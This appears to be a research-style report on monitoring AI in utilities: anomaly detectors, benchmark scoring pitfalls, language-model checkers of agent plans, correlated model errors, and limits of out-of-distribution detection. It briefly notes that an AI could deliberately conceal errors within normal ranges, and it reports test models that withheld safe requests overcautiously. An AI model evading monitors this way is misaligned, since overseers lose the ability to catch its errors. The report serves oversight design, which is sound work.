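Mathuros and colleagues also tried four methods of explaining why something was flagged. The best known, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), assigns each input a share of the model's output, using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) had already applied it to anomaly detectors.

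SHAP estimates how much each reading contributes to a detector's score. Suppose a detector gives a score of 9 to a record with two readings, tank level and flow. The score is 1 when typical values replace both readings, 4 when only the real level is restored, and 2 when only the real flow is restored. Restoring the level adds 3 to the score if it is done first and 7 if it is done second, so the level's average contribution is 5. Restoring the flow adds 1 or 5, for an average of 3. The two contributions add up to 8, the full rise from 1 to 9, and an operator would look at the level first because it contributed more. A real plant has too many combinations of readings to try them all, so SHAP estimates the contributions from a sample.

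The operator would receive these reasons in a message along with the flag. Venugopalan said in Live Science's *AI 'hallucinations' can lead to catastrophic mistakes* that the operator could then check the flag using the message and other resources at the plant. Such explanations may not improve people's decisions, even if they are accurate.

The researchers also proposed a score for the quality of the explanations, which was still in development in 2024. The University of Bristol, where the work took place, described it as a measure of an explanation's "perceived correctness and confidence". A plausible explanation could score well on perceived correctness even if it identified the wrong sensor, so operators would also need to know how often the explanations identify the real source of a fault.

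ECOD and DeepSVDD do not generate text, though headlines presented the work as a remedy for AI hallucinations. Eerke Boiten, a cybersecurity professor, told Live Science that the research was about responsibly using kinds of AI that do not cause hallucinations.

### Why published scores can mislead

A fault in a plant usually lasts for some time, and a detector may flag only part of it. Many studies score detectors with point adjustment, which counts the whole fault period as detected if the detector flags any moment within it. The practical reason, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), is that one alert at any point during the fault might be enough for a timely reaction. In an example from that evaluation, point adjustment raised the F1 score of one set of flags from 0.32 to 0.85.

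Point adjustment also rewards random guessing. Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags 1 percent of moments at random. Its chance of missing every moment of a 100-moment fault is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so point adjustment credits it with detecting the fault about 63 percent of the time.

Longer faults make this worse. The four-day SWaT test contains 54,621 seconds of attack and 395,298 seconds of normal operation, according to *DKD-KAN* (2026). If the 36 attacks that had a physical effect were equally long, each would last about 25 minutes, and the random detector would almost certainly flag at least one second of each.

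| Random flags on 1% of SWaT seconds | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds counted as caught | 546 | 54,621 |
| False alarms, in seconds | 3,953 | 3,953 |
| Precision | 12% | 93% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

These figures assume attacks of equal length, but experiments show the same problem. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) found that random scores could match the leading methods under point adjustment. Even without point adjustment, an untrained model performed about as well as existing detectors.

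Researchers have since proposed other measures, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven of them using detectors that guessed at random. On 250 test series, a single random attempt rarely came close to the best of six real detectors under any of the new measures. Random detectors did better when only the best of several attempts was reported, which is common practice in machine-learning research. Under affiliation-F1, a measure that gives credit for flags close in time to a fault, the best of three random attempts reached at least 90 percent of the best real score on a quarter of the series. Lyu recommends reporting a single run, or stating the number of runs, and using measures based on precision and recall.

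Test data also contains a far higher share of anomalies than a working plant should. In *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), anomalies make up 12.1 percent of the SWaT test data, 5.8 percent of the data from WADI, a connected water-distribution testbed, and 4.0 percent of HAI, a dataset that combines industrial equipment with simulated power generation. *PhaseNet++* (2026), which does not use point adjustment, rearranges the SWaT data into a test set with 546 attack windows and 2,080 normal ones, or 21 percent attacks. Some accounts give 5.8 percent for SWaT because they include the seven days of normal operation in the total.

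SWaT's 36 attacks with physical effects came at a rate of nine a day, whereas the chlorine AI makes less than one harmful recommendation a day. The random detector's precision is 12 percent on SWaT but would be 0.05 percent on the chlorine recommendations. A utility therefore cannot use a benchmark's precision figure to predict what share of its own flags will be correct.

### Later results on SWaT

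Without point adjustment, the learned detectors look much less impressive. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared several methods on SWaT. The table gives some of its results, rescaled so that a perfect score is 1. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous moment a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

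| Detector | F1 | AUC | Affiliation-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Autoencoder | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Convolutional network | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| LSTM, a network with memory | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The two networks with the best F1 scores have the worst affiliation-F1 scores, far below those of random guessing. By choosing which score to report, a developer could use the same experiment to present the LSTM as the best detector or as nearly the worst.

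Principal component analysis is much older and simpler than the neural networks. It finds the main ways in which readings vary together, rebuilds each record from those patterns and measures how far the result differs from the original. On SWaT it matched the networks on AUC, although the two best networks beat it on F1. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found more generally that simple methods performed at least as well as leading deep-learning detectors. They also replaced trained deep models with linear ones that performed about equally well. A utility should therefore try the simple method first, and use a neural network only if it does better on the utility's own data.

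In 2025, Venugopalan and Adepu introduced a simpler detector called GiBy. It resembles the tank balance, except that it learns its limits from data. For each sensor, it uses the states of the nearest valves and pumps. The first tank in SWaT has an inlet valve with three states (closed, moving and open) and an outlet pump with two (on and off), which gives six combinations. For each combination, GiBy records the highest and lowest tank level in the normal data, and the largest and smallest change from one second to the next.

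In the researchers' hypothetical example, with the valve closed and the pump off, the level normally changes by 0.0011 to 0.1570 units a second. A fall of 1.5316 units is outside that range, so GiBy raises a flag that lists the sensor, the state of the valve and pump, and the limit the reading crossed. The check takes less than a thousandth of a second per sensor.

GiBy detected 33 of 42 cases on SWaT, or 78.5 percent, counting some attacks on several devices as more than one case. Venugopalan and Adepu also report an accuracy of 97.7 percent for the same detector, which they get by treating six attacks as safe because the readings stayed within their normal limits. Neither figure accounts for false alarms.

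The redefinition makes some sense for an operator who wants to know only when the plant is leaving its safe range, but it is less suitable for monitoring an AI. In one of the missed attacks, a pump added acid to the water when it should have been off. GiBy raised no flag because the acidity stayed within its normal range, but the plant wasted acid. If an AI had made that decision, the error would have had no visible effect yet, but the same decision might be dangerous on a day when the acidity was already near its limit.

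GiBy also flags any combination of valve and pump states that is missing from its training data. It caught one attack because the main pump was off and the backup pump was running, which had never happened during the seven days of normal operation. An operator who switched to the backup pump for routine maintenance would trigger the same flag. Venugopalan and Adepu expect such false alarms to become rarer as staff review them and add the new states to the training data. Their work does not cover slow changes in the sensors and the plant over months or years.

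Hellsten, Kaski and Herttuainen (2026) write that poor explanations, high false-alarm rates and sensitivity to gradual changes in the plant often hold back the deployment of anomaly detectors, despite strong results in theory. Choosing a detector is also hard for a utility. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* notes that rankings can shift substantially with the measure and test procedure used, and *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it remains unclear which methods perform best.

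### Finding the cause of a deviation

Even a correct flag does not show what went wrong. If the probe at the outlet of the chlorine works shows too little chlorine, the AI may have recommended too small a dose. But the reading could have at least three other causes, and checking each one requires different evidence.

| Possible cause | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
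| The AI | It recommended too small a dose | The logged recommendation is lower than a chemist's calculation |
| The sensor | The outlet probe reads too low | A hand-tested water sample contains enough chlorine |
| The pump | It delivers less than the command requires | The chemical tank empties more slowly than the commands imply |
| An intruder | Someone changed the command on its way to the pump | The command at the pump differs from the logged recommendation |

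The University of Glasgow's *Data Driven Anomaly Detection and Explainability* notes that the effects of a system fault can be indistinguishable from those of an advanced attack. A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. If the probe is faulty but the operator blames the AI and manually increases the dose, too much chlorine would go into the water.

Explanation methods such as SHAP are supposed to narrow the search, and Fung and colleagues measured how well they do. They trained five kinds of detector on SWaT, WADI and a simulated chemical plant, with 156 manipulations of individual sensors and actuators. They knew which signal caused each anomaly, so they could check whether an explanation pointed to it. Earlier studies had reported good results, such as eight correct out of ten, but from only a few attacks.

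The simplest method ranks the signals by how far each departs from the detector's prediction. At the moment of detection, the top-ranked signal was the true source in only 39 percent of detected cases for the best detector and 8 percent for the worst. Even with the best detector, the true source was missing from the top ten in about a third of cases. SHAP did worse than this ranking on all three neural networks the researchers tested it with.

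Timing explains much of the failure. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor caused the membrane stage to shut down. The detector did not flag the attack until more than 100 seconds after it began, and by then many other signals had changed in response. If a detector flags an attack very early, most of the recent data is still normal and contains little evidence of the source. Explanations improved when the researchers used data that began exactly when the anomaly did, but an operator does not know that moment in advance. Combining several explanation methods gave better results than any single method.

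Newer methods try to account for time and for links between signals. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts SHAP to data in which the order of readings matters. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) reports an average improvement of about 20 percent over SHAP and another method when an attack involves several signals. Both methods can rank only the signals the detector receives. If those signals don't include the AI's recommendations, even a perfect method could only point to a pump or a sensor, and staff would still have to work out whether the AI was responsible.

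Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems. Some described false alarms that sent them on "wild goose chases", and others said that alerts lacked the context needed to trace a cause. The participants rated how useful a list of suspect signals would be, from 1 to 5. A list of five signals that omitted the true source 10 percent of the time scored 4.1 on average. The average fell to 1.6 when the list omitted the source half the time, which was closer to the performance of one of the detectors on SWaT at the moment of detection.

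## Using a second language model as the checker

Detectors that use sensor data are little help in checking an AI agent's plan. Suppose the agent at the chlorine plant again schedules both chlorine pumps for maintenance on the same day. The pumps are still running normally, so a statistical detector finds no anomaly until maintenance day, when the plant can't add chlorine. Some developers therefore have a second language model read the plan before a person or system carries it out.

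### How the check works

1. The agent writes a proposal, such as a switching plan for a power line, a work order or a new setting for a controller.
2. Software sends the proposal to the checker, along with the rules and evidence that apply to it. For the pumps, these might be the rule that one chlorine pump must always be available, and the maintenance calendar.
3. The checker returns a verdict with reasons, for example that the plan takes both pumps out of service on Tuesday.
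4. If the verdict is favourable, the software passes the proposal on. Otherwise it holds the proposal and either returns it to the agent for revision or sends it to a person.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a language-model checker for a simulated chemical plant. The checker receives the agent's proposed commands, the current readings, the suspected fault and the permitted range of each setting. It is instructed to check whether the commands address the fault, push the controls in the right direction, keep the plant away from its shutdown limits and are proportionate to the problem. The agent gets up to four attempts. If the checker rejects them all, the software sends no new command and the plant's ordinary controllers carry on.

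A language model can compare a plan with what someone asked for, which a statistical detector can't do. If an operator asks for a building to use less power in the early evening and the plan raises its use instead, every number in the plan may still be ordinary. *B2G-Agent* (2026), a system that turns written requests into calculations about buildings and the power grid, uses a language model to check whether the draft has left out or reversed any objectives. A separate check in the system looks for technical errors, such as running the right tools in the wrong order.

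### Tests in simulated grids and plants

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) reported some of the most favourable results. The system repairs faults on standard test grids, such as overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits and districts cut off from supply. A language model proposes a sequence of actions, and the software tries them on a copy of the grid. A validator then recalculates the power flows and either approves the result or undoes it and requests another plan. Four of the six language models tested as planners solved every scenario, including one with 29 simultaneous violations. The two smallest solved 63 and 44 percent.

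Zhang and colleagues did not run the system without its validator, so their results don't show how much the validator contributed. The validator also relies on a power-flow calculation rather than a second model's opinion of the plan.

A test in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) comes closer to measuring a language model's own judgement. Three Claude models had to decide whether groups of solar installations on a simulated grid could export more power without pushing the voltage too high. They could run a calculation based on the utility's records and read customers' meters. In one set of cases, the records contained an honest mistake that placed a solar installation on the wrong one of the three circuits, or phases, that make up the supply.

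In that set, 23 requests were unsafe. A simple script that trusted the calculation caused a voltage violation in 13 of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 4, Sonnet 5.5 in 1 and Opus 5.5 in none. But the models were also cautious when the records were correct and the requests were safe, releasing only 68 to 76 percent of the power requested. Adding written checking rules to the prompt changed the number of violations to 1 for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 2 for Opus, but with so few cases Xia could not tell these differences from chance.

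The requests in that test came from software, so the test shows how well a model can check but not what happens when the agent and the checker are prone to the same mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz tested that case with a checker that was a second call to the same model that had written the proposal. In 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which ended in a plant stop if no AI intervened, they compared this checker with no check, a simulation of the next 30 minutes, and a set of fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure.

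| Model that proposed the actions | No check | Second call to the same model | Simulation | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Plant stops in 100 runs | 43 | 46 | 38 | 32 |

The language-model checker helped once, made no difference twice and coincided with more stops twice. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each scenario only once per setup, so a difference of three stops in a hundred could easily be chance. The models were also small and far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Still, the test gives no sign that using the same small model as a checker protects a plant.

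In one scenario, a valve that releases hydrogen gradually lost capacity, and the agent responded by repeatedly cutting production and changing the pressure setting. The checker let through enough of these changes to upset the balance between the two halves of the plant. After the valve had recovered, a tank in the other half ran low and forced a shutdown. The agent failed in the same way with no check. With the simulation as the check, the system chose a different action and the plant kept running.

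Giving the models more information did not reliably help either. In a smaller follow-up, Vyas and Mercangöz added descriptions of the control loops and an operating manual to the agent's prompt. In several trials the models still proposed drawing more liquid from a tank that was already draining.

### How often both models are wrong

A bad plan gets through when the agent is wrong to propose it and the checker is wrong to approve it. If the two made their mistakes independently, the rate at which this happens would be the product of their error rates. If they tend to go wrong on the same cases, the rate is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula from statistics:

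P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent, and positive if they tend to coincide.

Suppose the agent is wrong 10 percent of the time and the checker 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.5 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.05). A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds 0.3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5 percent. The total can't exceed the checker's own error rate of 5 percent, which it reaches at a correlation of about 0.69.

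The next table applies this to 1,000 maintenance plans, 100 of them bad. In every row, the checker misjudges 50 plans by approving bad ones or holding good ones. The precision calculation counts each held plan as a flag.

| Correlation | Bad plans approved | Bad plans held | Good plans held | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| 0.69 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

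The checkers in the top and bottom rows are equally accurate, but the bottom one lets through ten times as many bad plans. The staff who handle its flags would still think it the best of the three, because every plan it holds is bad. The works could notice the problem only by also examining some of the approved plans.

### Evidence that language models share mistakes

Engineers have long tried to protect critical programs from bugs by having separate teams write several versions and comparing their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in a 1986 experiment and found that the versions' failures were not independent. Xia summarises this line of work as showing that such versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one cause defeats several safeguards at once, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure. The cause can be a requirement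 that every team finds confusing or, with two language models, a misconception that appears throughout the text both were trained on.

Several studies have since measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

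When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer as one another, even when they had neither in common. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A utility that buys its agent and its checker from different suppliers could unknowingly end up with such a pair.

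Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. In its basic form, the calculation is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

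Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 90 percent accurate and their mistakes are independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 percent, that is 9 points above the expected level out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives each answer. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

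Both studies also tested language models as judges of other models' answers. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a large Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41 percent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges. When a judge makes the same error as the model it is marking, it counts the wrong answer as right.

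Gorbett and colleagues studied the case closest to a checker's work, in which two models each accept or reject the same claim. They tested 15 models from five families on five datasets. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On a fourth, which contained simple factual statements, the figure was below 3 percent.

The 37 percent is not a forecast for a power or water company, because the researchers paired each true claim with a false one, making half of the claims false. If only one plan in 2,000 is bad, the share of bad plans among those that both models accept will be far smaller. A low rate of bad plans does not, however, reduce the share of the agent's errors that the checker misses.

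All three studies used general material, such as exam questions, reading-comprehension passages and film reviews, rather than switching plans or work orders. None included the strongest models of late 2026. Errors could be less correlated in a narrow technical task where the checker is given the plant's rules. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that they could also be more correlated, because a real checker reads what the other model wrote, whereas the models in their study judged fixed claims separately.

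### A more accurate checker or a different model family

The formula can be used to compare remedies. Gorbett and colleagues, using one of their methods, measured a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family. With that correlation and the same error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the two models would be wrong together about 2.9 percent of the time.

Choosing a checker from a different family lowered the correlation in their tests to 0.26. In the example, that would reduce the shared errors to 2.2 percent. A checker from the same family with half the error rate would reduce them further, to about 1.9 percent, if the correlation stayed the same. The correlation might rise, since accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. But even if the agent made all of the better checker's errors too, the shared errors could not exceed 2.5 percent, so greater accuracy is the safer choice.

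The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was smaller than this example suggests. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs within and across families, using classifiers that read the models' internal signals. With one type of classifier, both models accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With another, the rate rose from 8.4 percent in same-family pairs to 8.9 percent in mixed ones. Correlation accounted for about half of the shared mistakes, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. The rate varied from 0.5 to 29 percent between pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

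Adding more checkers has a similar limit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

A utility should therefore test the pair of models it plans to use by giving both of them old plans whose faults are known. If it has no such plans, it can use a partial substitute from Gorbett and colleagues, which is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that the backup pump is available on Tuesday, and both also accept that it is not, they share at least one error, and the utility can tell this without looking up the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on three datasets and found that it revealed 30 to 78 percent of the errors that pairs of models shared, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes. The method can't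 reveal an error that both models make consistently, such as accepting that the pump is available and rejecting the opposite claim when the pump is actually unavailable.

### Independent evidence

Even a checker that reasons perfectly can approve a bad plan if its information is wrong. If the agent and the checker both rely on the same faulty sensor or outdated drawing, replacing one of the models will not correct the error.

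Xia measured this with a conventional calculation as the check instead of a language model. The calculation predicted the voltage after a group of solar installations raised their output. The check approved 3 percent of the unsafe requests when the records were correct, and 42 percent when they placed one installation on the wrong phase. The second figure was higher because the calculation, though correct, used records that did not match the real grid.

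The remedy drew on evidence from outside those records. The software read four customers' meters near the installations, added the predicted rise in voltage to each reading, and rejected the request if any total was above the limit. This lowered unsafe approvals from 42 to 28 percent. A second method tried out a quarter or half of the requested change and compared the measured effect with the predicted one. On its own, it lowered unsafe approvals to 21 percent, and the two methods together lowered them to 12 percent. When the records understated the electrical resistance of a line, using both methods reduced unsafe approvals from 24 to 10 percent.

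The 12 percent remained partly because the meters were not fully independent. The utility's software relied on the same faulty phase labels to decide which meter belonged to which circuit. A buyer who asks for an independent sensor should also ask where its labels, settings and calibration come from.

The extra evidence also made the check reject more safe requests when the records were correct, 22 percent compared with 3 percent for the calculation alone. The share would probably be lower in ordinary operation, because Xia deliberately set every safe request within 1 percent of the voltage limit, where small meter errors matter most.

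### Calculation in place of judgement

Software can answer some questions about a plan. For example, a power-flow program can calculate whether a line will overload after a switch opens. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) placed such a calculation between a source of grid commands and a small simulated grid. The source was set up to propose unsafe actions most of the time. It did so in 421 of 500 trials, and the calculation stopped every unsafe action.

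That result depended on a correct model of the grid. When the real lines could carry 20 percent less than the model assumed, the rate of unsafe acceptance rose to 30 percent. With errors of up to 20 percent in the measured loads, the rate was 5.6 percent. The simulation that Vyas and Mercangöz used was likewise an exact copy of their plant, and no real utility has such a copy. The simulation was also slow. When GPT-5 nano decided only at new events, an average decision took 118 seconds with the simulation and 20 seconds with the language-model checker. The researchers paused the simulated plant during decisions in both cases.

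Checking a plan against fixed rules takes less computation than using a second language model. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a rule-based check can establish whether the equipment named in a plan exists and whether the plant can reach the proposed state, but not how the plant will behave on the way there. Simulation covers that behavior but takes more computation than the rules.

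The rules in the chemical-plant test required the agent to cite readings from a trusted log and list the procedural steps it had followed. A fault diagnosis written by a language model did not count as evidence. These rules gave the fewest stops overall, mostly because of their effect on the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. When a pump failed, that model did nothing if its proposals went unchecked, but with the rules in place it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the model may have improved partly because filling in the required record steered it towards a usable command.

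Several designs now use calculation as the main check. The validation agent in *From Detection to Action* (2026), which describes another system for handling plant faults, relies mainly on rules and measured criteria, although language models write the plans. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which is not about infrastructure, uses a language model for advice but never lets its approval override a rejection by a mechanical check.

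The chlorine works could divide the job in the same way. If the calendar is accurate, a few lines of code can reliably reject any plan that leaves the works without a chlorine pump. The language model can read what the code can't, such as a technician's note that the backup pump cuts out in hot weather. If the model flagged a problem, that would be a good reason to hold the plan for a person to check, though the person could also make mistakes. A plan that the code had rejected would stay blocked even if the model approved it.

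## What anomaly detection cannot catch

Statistical detectors do not share a language model's misconceptions, but they measure only how unusual a result is, and the operator needs to know whether it is wrong. A result at the chlorine works can be unusual, wrong, both or neither.

| | The recommended dose is right | The recommended dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | On a mild day the AI recommends 2.0 milligrams per litre, which is what the water needs. The monitor stays silent, correctly. | On a cold night the AI recommends 2.0, but the water needs 2.8. The monitor stays silent and misses the fault. |
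| **Unusual** | After a storm the AI recommends 3.6, and the muddy water needs it. The monitor raises a false alarm. | The chlorine probe fails and reads zero, so the AI recommends 9. The monitor raises a correct flag. |

An anomaly detector flags unusual recommendations, but the operator wants it to flag harmful ones. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because the harmful dose of 2.0 is in the middle of the normal range. A monitor that checks only dose size would have to flag nearly every ordinary recommendation to catch it.

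### Errors on familiar data

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar data would miss. They gave image classifiers a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar pictures and, knowing which were which, simulated a detector that rejected every unfamiliar picture and accepted every familiar one. In one group of 18 tests, the unfamiliar pictures showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned. In at least half of those tests, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar pictures were ordinary ones that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated.

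Anomaly detection could catch a much smaller share of errors in a working plant, because that share depends on how common unfamiliar data is. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 familiar cases and gets 50 wrong, then handles 1,000 unfamiliar cases and gets them all wrong. A detector that flags every unfamiliar case and no familiar ones would catch 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95 percent. With only 10 unfamiliar cases, it would catch 10 of 60 errors, or 17 percent.

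The opposite mistake is to reject unfamiliar data that the AI handles well. One of the classifiers was right on 93.7 percent of the original pictures. At double the brightness, it was still right on 80.4 percent, so a detector that rejected all the brighter pictures would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one. At four times the brightness, accuracy fell to 37.9 percent, but there was no obvious point at which the pictures became unfamiliar.

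Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that how well a monitor spotted unfamiliar inputs was a poor guide to how well it spotted errors. A utility therefore cannot choose a monitor by how well it spots unfamiliar inputs.

A later paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), questions whether common detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence or internal features can recognise unfamiliar data. A classifier learns only the features it needs for its task. Li and colleagues trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped so much with those for cats that a Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dosing AI could have the same weakness. If it learned to predict doses without using the water's colour, its internal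 features may not change when the colour does.

Confidence scores did little better. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. Increasing model size improved this only slowly. Another remedy measures how much the plausible versions of a model disagree. It became less effective as the training data grew, because more data leaves fewer plausible versions.

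Some errors follow a pattern, though. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) studied a model used in managing computing resources and found that its large errors clustered in a distinct region of the data. None of the model's eight input measurements revealed that region on its own, but a monitor that examines all eight together might. The study counted an input as unfamiliar whenever the model's error passed a threshold, so it cannot show how often the model fails on familiar data.

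### Five blind spots

Anomaly detection can miss an error that looks plausible, such as the wrong dose on the cold night. It can also miss a forecast of evening electricity demand that is 3 percent too low, because the forecast would be correct for a slightly milder evening. A monitor that examines the dose together with the temperature and flow might detect the wrong dose, since cold nights usually need more chlorine. But if the AI was already making the same mistake when the works collected the monitor's training data, the monitor will have learned the wrong dose as normal. Catching the error then requires a separate way to determine the right dose, such as a chemist's calculation.

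A monitor can miss slow drift if it learns to treat the drift as normal. Suppose the filters at the works age and let through more organic matter, which uses up chlorine. The AI does not fully compensate, so the chlorine left in the treated water starts at 1.0 milligram per litre and falls by 0.01 a week. The monitor flags any reading more than 0.15 below its learned average. If it keeps its original average, it will flag the drop after about 15 weeks.

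Now suppose the works retrains the monitor every four weeks on the latest four weeks of data. Leaving aside daily variation, the reading is never more than 0.06 below the learned average, so the monitor raises no flag. After a year, chlorine has fallen to 0.48, less than half the original level. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends watching for changes over short and long periods, and notes that a detection can trigger retraining of both the AI and its detector. Before retraining, staff need to find out whether the change is harmless. They can also keep the original monitor running alongside the new one and set a minimum chlorine level that retraining never alters.

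Anomaly detection cannot catch a faulty sensor that the AI and the monitor share. Suppose the AI aims for 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre, but the probe reads 0.4 too low. The AI raises the dose until the probe reads 1.0, when the water contains 1.4. A monitor that uses the same probe also receives a reading of 1.0. The plant appears more normal as the AI controls the reading more precisely. This is a common-cause failure, like a misconception that two language models share, and only a second probe or a hand-tested sample would expose it.

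Anomaly detection cannot catch an AI that reliably pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the operators of a water treatment plant tell an AI to use as little chlorine as possible while keeping at least 0.5 milligrams per litre in the water that leaves the plant. Chlorine breaks down in the pipes, and if half of it disappears each day, water that leaves with 0.5 milligrams per litre and takes two days to reach a distant village arrives with only 0.125. Every reading at the plant matches the AI's usual behaviour, because the AI has pursued the same goal since its first day. To find the fault, someone has to measure the outcome that matters, in this case the chlorine at the village taps.

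Anomaly detection cannot catch a hazard that does not affect the data it receives. Suppose an AI recommends closing a circuit breaker to restore a line after a power cut. The breaker is open and the line carries no current, as usual after a fault, but a repair crew is working on the line under a permit that exists only on paper. The AI and its monitor would receive the same data if nobody were there, so no monitor limited to that data, however advanced, could tell the two situations apart. The utility has to record the permit where the software can read it, or put a physical lock on the breaker.

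An AI that deliberately concealed its errors could also keep its outputs within the normal range. Rao and colleagues list detecting deceptive behaviour among the difficulties of monitoring.

### The limit on what a detector can learn

A better algorithm cannot remove the problem entirely. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in a 2022 conference paper, which they extended in 2024 as *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, that no method can learn to recognise every kind of unfamiliar data. By "learn" they mean that the method's detector gets as close as desired to the best one available as the number of training examples grows, with a single guarantee that covers every case.

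The proof makes three main assumptions: the method trains only on familiar data; the unfamiliar data can be anything, including data that partly overlaps with familiar data; and the method has at least two detectors to choose from that differ in what they flag.

Two imaginary water works show why the result holds. At both, a water main bursts on 100 of every 2,000 days. The other 1,900 days are ordinary, and 19 of them have high flow. At the first works, a burst always produces the same high flow as on those 19 days and changes no other reading. At the second, a burst leaves the flow normal but produces a very low pressure that never occurs on ordinary days.

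| Rule for high flow | Mistakes at the first works | Mistakes at the second works |
|---|---|---|
| Flag it | 19 false alarms | 19 false alarms |
| Accept it | 100 missed bursts | None, if the detector flags low pressure |

The best rule is to flag high flow at the first plant and accept it at the second. But the training data comes only from ordinary days, which are identical at the two plants. A method trained on this data cannot distinguish the plants, and data from more ordinary days would not help.

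Anomaly detection can be impossible to learn even when unfamiliar data never overlaps with familiar data. In a second result, Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity, assuming that any given input would be flagged by at least one of them and that there is no upper limit on how many different inputs they can accept. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that separation alone is not enough to make detection learnable, even without a limit on the detectors' complexity and even if the amount of training data needed may differ from case to case.

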